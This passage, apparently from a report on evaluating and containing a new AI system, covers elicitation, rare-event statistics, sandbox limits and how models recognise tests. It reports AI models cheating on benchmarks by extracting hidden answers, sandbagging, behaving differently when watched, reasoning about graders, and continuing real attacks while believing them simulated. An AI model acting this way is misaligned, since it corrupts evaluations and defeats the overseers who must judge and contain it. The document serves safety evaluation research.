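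ARC Prize still reports the standard result because a simple scaffold shared by all models allows a consistent comparison. This is sensible for ranking models, but a safety team should rely on the higher score, because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the scaffold that suits it best. A team that tested Astra only with the standard scaffold and low effort would have recorded 17.5% for a system capable of scoring 98%. Such a mistake is more likely with an unknown algorithm, which comes with no advice from its maker about the right settings.

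### Fixed budgets and extra attempts

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none.

Astra resolved a third conjecture during the same run. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the testers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. This gave Astra a larger budget than they intended. When they recalculated the costs, the third solution came to $405, so they left it out of the score. This was correct under their rules, but the official score therefore omits a capability they had seen.

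They also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68, including two that it resolved only once in three tries. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

Astra failed to solve another 56 conjectures in two to five attempts each, 172 in total. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra solved five of these, and at least five of the other 12 must be among the 56. Solutions found by others don't show that Astra could have found them in Epoch AI's tests. But despite the 172 failures, the 56 problems were probably not all beyond AI, which seems to have solved at least one of them within two months.

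Successes on this test are unusually trustworthy because it can be scored more strictly than most tests of dangerous capabilities. The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a separate program checks the proof from scratch in another container. Neither container has network access. The model can alter anything in its own container, but only the text of the proof leaves it. A false success would require a flaw in the checking software or a bad translation of the conjecture into Lean.

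### Successes obtained by cheating

A score is no longer a lower bound on a model's capability if the model earned part of it by cheating. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

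METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to expose information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

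METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours) using its usual method, which counts cheating as failure. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Discarding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

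The lowest figure is the safest lower bound on ordinary programming skill, but it may still be much too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. The highest figure includes credit for work the model did not do. But the cheating is also evidence that the model can find flaws in a test environment, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to contain the model.

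METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared with it. This is a reasonable judgement, but it depends partly on the developer's own evidence. (OpenAI also had to approve the published report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

Tests that record only passes and failures can miss cheating. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproducing code from memory after being told not to. Its answers were correct, so a pass/fail result would not have shown that it broke the rule.

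### What copies add

Researchers can run many copies of a model to estimate how often it succeeds, and compare groups of copies to find out which change in the setup made a difference.

Researchers could, for example, measure the effect of each of the two memory settings that OpenAI changed for GPT-5.6 Sol by running some copies with neither setting, some with only the first, some with only the second and some with both. They can't analyse Epoch AI's extra attempts on the Erdős problems this way, because the budgets and the agent settings both varied.

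Comparisons based on few runs can mislead. If a model succeeds 10% of the time with one tool and 30% with another, ten runs with each will show no advantage for the better tool about 19% of the time. With 100 runs of each, this would almost never happen.

Researchers can also restart a run from the middle if they have saved the conversation and the contents of the sandbox. If a model usually gets stuck at step 17 of an attack, they can restart it there with a hint. If it then finishes the attack, it lacked one piece of knowledge that a human accomplice might be able to supply, so it is probably closer to being dangerous than a model that gets stuck again at step 18.

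### The rule of three

Researchers often hope to see no harmful behaviour at all. If a harmful event has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then the chance of seeing none in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. So we set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

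n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful events is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If people use the system a million times under the same conditions, that rate would produce 3,000 harmful events. The true number may be zero, but 1,000 clean runs cannot rule out a rate that would be disastrous at that scale.

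Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 runs would show no events 99% of the time, while a million uses would produce about ten. To lower the upper bound to one expected event in a million uses, researchers would need about three million runs without an event. To limit the chance of even one event in those uses to 5%, they would need about 58 million.

The test of Kimi K3 is a small real example. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, has 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41, while the strongest models averaged 20. If the 41 results are independent, the rule gives an upper bound of about 7% on Kimi K3's success rate for similar tasks with the same set-up. They may well not be independent, because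 one missing skill could cause all 41 failures.

### Why identical copies are not independent evidence

Copies that exchange messages are not independent, as OpenAI's message board showed. Even copies kept completely apart have the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and blind spots.

If researchers give one prompt to 1,000 copies of a model, the random choices in each run may well be independent. The results then provide a good estimate of how the model responds to that prompt, but little evidence about how it responds to others. For instance, the model with the planted date trigger would pass a million tests that gave the year as 2023.

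Suppose researchers write 20 prompts and give each to 50 copies. If the behaviour depends entirely on the prompt, the 1,000 runs contain only 20 independent observations. The rule of three with n = 20 then gives an upper bound of about 15% on the share of prompts that trigger the behaviour, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent runs. Fifty new prompts would usually be more informative than running another 1,000 copies on the old ones.

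The Erdős results show how much success can depend on the task. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts reported for the five conjectures it solved and the 56 it repeatedly failed to solve. The average success rate, about 7%, describes neither group. If every attempt had had a 7% chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts on a single conjecture would have been about one in seven million. Yet Astra did this on problem 74, while failing every attempt on the 56 unsolved conjectures.

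Repeated successes can also use the same argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same and its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments. The problems are also not fully independent, since seven concern the same kind of number set and one new insight might conceivably solve all seven.

A security test from November 2026 gives a hint that copies of the same model may share a blind spot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the firm A Security ran each of seven models three times on websites with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, the highest rate of any model, but its three runs together did not find them all. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, yet found every flaw at least once. If each DeepSeek run had missed one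 of 14 flaws at random, the chance of all three missing the same one would have been about 1 in 200. Three runs per model is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if the copies were making the same mistake.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A test with no failures may contain more information than the rule of three can use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how close a model came to misbehaving, even if it never did.

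For each query, Jones and colleagues measure the probability that it produces a particular behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, though a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they try to predict how high those probabilities become as the number of queries grows.

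They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which is higher when p is higher. In the upper tail, they assume that the fraction of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), approximately follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The threshold for the worst query in n is then the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n, which gives

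ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The slope a is negative, so the threshold rises with n. Each tenfold increase in n shrinks −log p for the worst query by the same factor.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has −log p = 10, or a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the worst of 1,000 has −log p = 8, or about 1 in 3,000. The tenfold increase in queries multiplied −log p by 0.8. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, the worst of 100,000 queries will have −log p = 8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 5.12, or about 1 in 170. A tester who has never seen a failure could still predict that someone will find a query that causes one about once in every 170 tries.

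Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is an improvement for safety because an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

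They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model various jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no bad answer in the test sample had a probability above 0.5, which is the case that matters most. A model's choice between two written answers may not match what it would do in a sandbox with real tools.

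The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who study the model and adapt will break this assumption, as will ordinary users who find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion remains untested.

Estimating such probabilities for sandboxed agents is also expensive. Jones and colleagues could often calculate a probability in a single pass through the model because they were looking for a specific short output. An agent's behaviour may emerge only after hours of work, so researchers would have to estimate its probability by repeating the whole task. At $300 an attempt, repeating each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would cost $30 million. Measuring partial progress can provide some of the same information for less money. For example,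 GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average on the simulated company network and Kimi K3 reached step 17, a difference that shows up even in failed attempts.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It did not train these models and has to rely largely on what their developers publish, so it is in much the same position as a laboratory with an unknown algorithm.

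To evaluate GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. The model therefore stayed the same throughout testing, with no company filter between it and the testers. For tasks that needed tools, CAISI used the standard agent in Inspect, whose sandboxes it had adopted with help from UK AISI. The agent could use up to a million tokens per task, with input tokens weighted less than output tokens.

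A low score from an unfamiliar model may mean that the testers set it up badly. CAISI therefore used the developer's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce the developer's scores on two benchmarks. Reproducing those scores showed that the model was running properly, but both benchmarks are question-and-answer tests, so they didn't show whether the agent scaffold suited the model.

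CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its security skills were close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. To make such comparisons, CAISI fits a model from educational testing to the results. Each AI system i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

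pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

This puts systems on one scale even when they have not all taken the same tests. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore has more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. On tasks where GPT-5.5 has an even chance, DeepSeek would succeed about 7% of the time. A single scale can hide the fact that a model is very strong in a dangerous subject if it is weak in most others, so CAISI also fits a separate scale for security.

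Based on DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro appeared about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. It used nine benchmarks, two of them not public, across five subjects, and committed to the set before seeing the results. This matters because a developer can choose the tests that make its model look best, and a government can choose the ones that make it look worst. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the commerce secretary said it showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST.

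On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's private programming benchmark, they scored 44% and 78%. The gap may be wider on the private benchmark because the training data included questions from the public one, or because the private test is harder or requires different skills. Either way, the public benchmark alone would have made the two models seem much closer than they were on the private tasks.

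CAISI gave all the models the same agent and budget, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a common scaffold can hold one model back by a large margin. Part of an eight-month gap could therefore come from unequal elicitation. Scores also vary when the same centre repeats a test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later.

The joint assessment was also narrower than CAISI's other evaluations. The testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were due for release, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few security tests. They estimated its overall security ability from a single benchmark, so they gave the estimate a wide margin of error.

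CAISI describes its results on GLM-5.2's safeguards as a lower bound too. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of the exploit-development tasks in the benchmark. CAISI used only prompts to try to get around the refusals. It did not test altered versions of the model, though anyone with the weights can alter it to remove the refusals. A developer that keeps its weights private can fix a weakness found after release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Those people can keep improving the scaffold, increasing the budget and training the model further long after the official test ends.

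## Why behaviour in the sandbox may differ from behaviour outside

A program can behave well in every test and badly afterwards, even if the isolation held and the log is accurate. The test may have lacked whatever would prompt the bad behaviour. The program may have detected the test and acted differently. The behaviour may depend on a condition that the test did not meet, such as a date or a particular network. Or the program may change after the test, as it gathers memories, gains tools or meets other programs. Each of these explanations calls for different precautions, though the log looks equally uneventful in every case.

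### What the sandbox leaves out

Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a video game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of a system producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

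Both habits lead to the same behaviour in the original levels, so a million more runs there would not show which one the program had learned. A single level with the coin somewhere else probably would. None of this requires the program to deceive anyone, or even to have any notion of a test.

Short tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in long runs. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then wrote new tests based on them. The company now thinks a useful evaluation should match the variety and length of the runs a model will make in real use. A laboratory with an unknown algorithm, however, has no incidents to learn from and has to guess what real use will look like.

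### Programs that wait for a condition

A dangerous program may do no damage in a sandbox because the conditions that trigger the damage are absent, whether or not it can detect that it is being observed. The Michelangelo virus, which spread in the early 1990s, damaged disks only on 6 March. An analyst who ran it on 5 March could have watched it spread without seeing any damage. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, infected many ordinary computers but sabotaged only industrial equipment arranged in a particular way.

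Some malware stays inactive when it detects signs of a sandbox. An analyst may be able to trigger it by making the sandbox look like an ordinary office computer. That would not have helped with the Michelangelo virus, which activated on a particular date, so the analyst had to change the clock or find the date check in the code.

A learned system may behave dangerously only under certain conditions, such as after a particular date. Researchers can change the sandbox's clock, but they can't look up the condition in the system's weights, so they have to guess which conditions matter. If 20 conditions can each be present or absent, such as a particular language or a connection to a bank, there are about a million combinations (2²⁰). Turning everything on at once would reveal a behaviour that needs only one of them, provided none of the others suppresses it. A behaviour that needs a particular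 combination could take far longer to find.

### Programs that change after the test

*SeClaw* (2026), a security test for AI agents, creates a new container for each run and destroys it afterwards. This makes the runs comparable, but no run tests an agent with a month of accumulated notes.

An agent's tools may change just as quickly. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that can use add-ons called skills, which users share on a public site. The second most downloaded skill lets an agent find and add more skills by itself. A test of such an agent covers only the skills it had when tested.

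Contact with other agents can also change behaviour. In a study called "Agents of Chaos", covered in Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly*, researchers gave OpenClaw agents simulated personal data and a shared chat server, and some agents passed unsafe practices on to others. The study took place in a sandbox, so testers can examine this kind of influence if they include other agents, but they can't include every agent that a released system might meet.

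### An agent that worked out where it was

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a 2026 experiment in which staff put the agent OpenClaw in one of the institute's sandboxes and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first, they blocked all outside network access except for the internal relays it needed to reach its language models.

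The agent inferred that it was in a sandboxed evaluation by combining what it found there with what it already knew about the institute's work. It learned the institute's name from references left in the network settings and security certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a leftover username. It also obtained a list of over a thousand models and used their names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research. Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information.

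The experiment shows what an agent can find out when asked to investigate. An agent busy with a programming task might never investigate, and the institute did not report whether the discovery changed this agent's behaviour. But an agent can suspect that it is being tested without knowing who is running the test.

### Why removing clues may fail

AISI warns that removing everything that could identify a sandbox may not disguise it, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test. Real computers contain old files, half-finished projects and other people's messages.

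As an invented example, suppose that one in ten of the environments a system encounters is a test, and that 80% of tests look empty, compared with 2% of real environments. The probability that an empty environment is a test is then

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 82%.

The researchers can lower this figure only by making test environments look like something common in real use. That is much more work than deleting one more suspicious file, which does not lower the figure.

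Stronger models may also need fewer superficial clues to recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that the smaller models it studied recognised tests by the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation. All the models were small by current standards, so the pattern may not extend to the strongest systems. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI also finds that each generation of its models detects tests better than the last, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next.

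### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 records of models being tested and 333 of models in real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered up to five short questions about a record and scored it by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

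The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which the study didn't check. The scores also depend partly on writing style, since every model that judged the records found those produced by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

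Smaller open-weight models did worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on a similar task, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. The paper then used prompts where some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, so that model had mostly been recognising the format.

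A model may also say, without being asked, that it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined an experimental part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, which was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. According to their post on OpenAI's research blog, the share of alignment test runs in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training. The model had not trained on alignment tests, so the habit must have come from training on other tasks.

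Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, as Forkast reports. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes this finding to Neo Research, whose tests included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models reliably. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, and the lower rate for GPT-5.6 Sol may mean only that it mentions being tested less often.

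### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A test can still be accurate if the system recognises it and does exactly what it would have done anyway. Let t be the share of test runs in which a system believes it is in a test, and u the share of real runs in which it believes so. Let a be its rate of harmful behaviour when it believes it is in a test, and b the rate when it does not. If the tasks are otherwise the same, the real rate of harm exceeds the test rate by

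(t − u)(b − a).

Suppose a system believes it is being tested in 70% of test runs and 15% of real runs, and causes harm in 1% of runs when it believes this and 10% when it doesn't. The test would show harm in 3.7% of runs, while the real rate would be about 8.7%. If the system's belief had no effect on how often it caused harm, the two rates would be equal, however well it recognised tests. Studies of recognition mostly measure how often systems recognise tests, or how easily they could tell tests from real use. Evidence on how much this belief changes the rate of harm is more mixed.

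*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the clearest effect, from a small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2. On a task with a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of the other tempting tasks, but it did cheat on a programming benchmark with accidental flaws. This is what one would expect from a model that recognises traps, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

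Telling a model that someone may be watching can have a similar effect. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes a study in which researchers in India asked ten models to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. On average, the models followed the rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often when the prompt suggested monitoring than when it ruled monitoring out. The researchers worded the rules differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

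Telling models that a situation is real can make them more careful, as can mentioning a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models a set of harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0%. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Perhaps any sign that the answer mattered made the models more cautious.

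Recognition can also increase without a lasting change in behaviour. In one of the o3 tests, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which gave it an incentive to falsify the copy. During training, the model reasoned more and more about who might be checking and what they would reward, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended near its starting level. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical forum post, disputes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's interpretation of such reasoning.

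In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations during real programming work. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that models will behave better when tested. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test runs and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

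The models' behaviour depended most on what they thought the test was measuring. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because a model looking for planted instructions is more likely to distrust a warning. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model appear more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

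A model's ability to recognise tests can also prevent evaluators from reaching any verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often identified the situation as a test. The forum post *GPT-6 Astra* raises a similar doubt about OpenAI's model, whose good alignment scores are hard to interpret because it readily recognises tests and is good at evading monitors.

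A system might deliberately underperform in a capability test to appear less dangerous, which is called sandbagging. The testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) could not reliably distinguish models trained to underperform from ordinary ones.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the prompts had ruled out internet access, so the models' belief that they were in an exercise was reasonable at first. When signs appeared that this belief was wrong, the three models reacted differently from one another.

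In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 identified early on that uploading its harmful package would be a real and unacceptable attack if it was on the real internet. It then reasoned, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it treated the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that the setting was staged. A correct date can look wrong to a model because its training data ends before it is used. When real security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 mistook them for scripted characters.

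For most of its run, the third model, an internal research model, treated the real machines it found as simulated. After breaking into one, it discovered that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, identified it as real, and stopped.

The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic finds encouraging. But the company warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and the research model may have had the clearest sign that its target was real. It had also broken in before it stopped.

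A system doesn't have to be certain that a target is real before it has good reason to stop. Suppose it is 95% confident that it is in a simulation. Continuing is worse on average if

0.05 × (cost of a real attack) > 0.95 × (cost of an abandoned test),

which is true whenever a real attack costs more than 19 times as much as an abandoned test. Breaking into a company will usually meet that condition. Mythos 5 had identified the danger itself and could have stopped to ask, if the test had given it someone to ask.

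### What habits sandboxes teach

Companies also train models in sandboxes, and deleting a copy does not undo the changes training made to the weights. A model rewarded for successfully attacking thousands of realistic but fictional companies, with no harm to anyone, might learn to treat any realistic target as fictional. Anthropic points out that security exercises commonly include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real. It is unknown whether such training contributed to the July incidents.

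A model may also learn to disregard warnings. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, researchers told a model that a human would review its response, but this did not completely stop it from gaming the task. When it still did so, it often reasoned that the warning was a bluff and that the dataset was probably too large for anyone to review. A model could disbelieve a real warning in real use in the same way.

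Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario. During o3's training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and it sometimes searched its environment for a grader. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be checked may behave badly when it believes nobody is checking, for example if it concludes that a customer with strict privacy rules keeps no logs.

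So far, such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal programming conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT conversations. The much higher rates in Hsu and Arnesen's study come from situations chosen to resemble a safety test. All these figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote down.

Laboratories could reduce the problem by giving models accurate descriptions of their environments. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently towards real systems if the prompt had said it had internet access. Anthropic would have needed to know about the connection to say this, but a laboratory that is unsure can at least avoid stating unchecked claims as fact.

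### More realistic tests

A more realistic test includes more of what would prompt a behaviour and is harder to recognise as a test, but it takes longer to build. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent went through the real process of submitting an iPhone app. Setting up the agent, its accounts and the logging took about eight hours of work and $50 in computing charges. At that rate, preparing 1,000 tasks would take one person working full time about four years.

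Researchers can save some of this work by taking real conversations, removing the last response, and having the new model write its own. But Li and colleagues found that the original model's style was still detectable even when they replaced the last nine messages. Agents are harder to test this way because someone also has to simulate the responses of the tools they use. Infobae reports that OpenAI has warned that inconsistencies in those simulated responses can reveal the test.

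The more closely fictional targets resemble real ones, the less a model can infer from a target looking real. Tests that a model cannot recognise as tests could therefore make Mythos 5's mistake more likely outside the sandbox, particularly if developers also train models in the same environments.

### Comparison with real use

Researchers can check a test by comparing its results with what happens in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Without that comparison, OpenAI might have assumed that its models' poor results on the warnings test reflected their behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test runs with real cases only approximately, so some of the difference in results may come from differences in the tasks, and they caution that six models are too few for broad conclusions.

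An algorithm in quarantine has no record of real use to compare with its test results. A laboratory can compare an earlier model's test results with its behaviour after release, and assume that the same test will be about as accurate for the new algorithm. This assumption is weakest for a system that has just exceeded expectations, because such a system may also be better at recognising tests. The alternative is to release the new system to a small group and monitor it closely, but very rare behaviour is unlikely to appear in a small release, and any harm the system caused would be real.

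### Inspecting internal activity

With access to the weights, researchers can look for signs of recognition that a model does not put into words. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, each with one version that mentioned a real user and another that mentioned an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and averaged the difference between the two versions. This gave them a direction v, scaled to length 1. The score for a new prompt x is then

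s(x) = a(x) · v,

where a(x) is the activity that x produces. A low score means that the activity resembles the response to an evaluator.

In all six models, this score could distinguish test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At some other layers it did worse than chance. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the correlation between mentioning a test and the internal score never exceeded 0.19. Someone reading a model's reasoning can therefore miss recognition that is present inside the model. However, the internal score might reflect the format of the prompts, and it doesn't show whether recognition affects what the model does.

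To check whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test, researchers can suppress the internal signal of that recognition in some copies, leave the others alone and give both groups the same task. If the copies with the suppressed signal behave worse, the others' good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. Singh and Chaudhary combined this kind of suppression with cleaned-up prompts, and changed the models' behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts that had triggered strong recognition of a test.

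Suppression can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that one of their models returned empty responses at some settings. Researchers therefore need a third group of copies that receive an equally strong change in a random direction. Nayan and colleagues used random controls like these, and they did not have the effect that the real signal had. Even a successful experiment applies only to the tests the researchers tried, and it requires access that outside testers of a closed model usually lack.

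Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers try to stop a model from recognising tests by training against its written reasoning, or against a detector of its internal activity, the model may instead learn to avoid detection. In one o3 test, the model had to log values that broke a limit, but it could falsify the log. Its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of capability training and release, while metagaming in its written reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act honestly for good reasons or learned to stop writing about the grader.

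## Deciding whether the algorithm is a threat

Test results may understate what the system can do and misrepresent how it will behave, but the laboratory still has to decide whether to release the system, restrict it, retrain it or keep it contained.

### What makes a system a threat

Whether an algorithm is a threat depends on its capability, disposition and access, and on the safeguards around it. Access means the tools, networks and data the algorithm can reach, and who can use it. Safeguards are measures that might stop a harmful attempt from doing damage, such as filters, monitors and isolation.

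For a given kind of harm, the risk per task is roughly

P(attempt) × P(success, given the attempt and the access) × P(safeguards fail).

Suppose a system tries to break out of its permitted network in one task out of 10,000, is skilled enough to succeed half the time, and gets past the monitors in one attempt out of ten. It would then break out about once in 200,000 tasks. A laboratory can lower that rate by reducing any of the three factors, but the factors tend to be correlated. A more capable system succeeds more often and is also better at getting past monitors, so doubling its skill may more than double the risk.

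OpenAI distinguishes two ways a model could cause severe harm. It might take unauthorised actions itself, or a person might use it to attack someone. In the second case, the person's intentions matter more than the model's disposition, and a perfectly obedient model may be the most dangerous kind. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the refusals and run the model without monitors, so whether the model is a threat depends almost entirely on what it can do.

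### Presuming danger

The case for treating a new system as dangerous until someone has cleared it has five premises.

1. Nobody knows the full capability of the new system, because test scores give only a lower bound.
2. Some systems that would produce the same scores could do severe harm, and some of that harm would be permanent.
3. A false clearance therefore costs much more than a false alarm. A laboratory can release a harmless system next month, but it can't recall stolen weights.
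4. Isolation lowers the risk in the meantime, at a cost the laboratory can bear.
5. The developer chose to build the system and is the only one able to run most of the tests, so it should have to produce the evidence.

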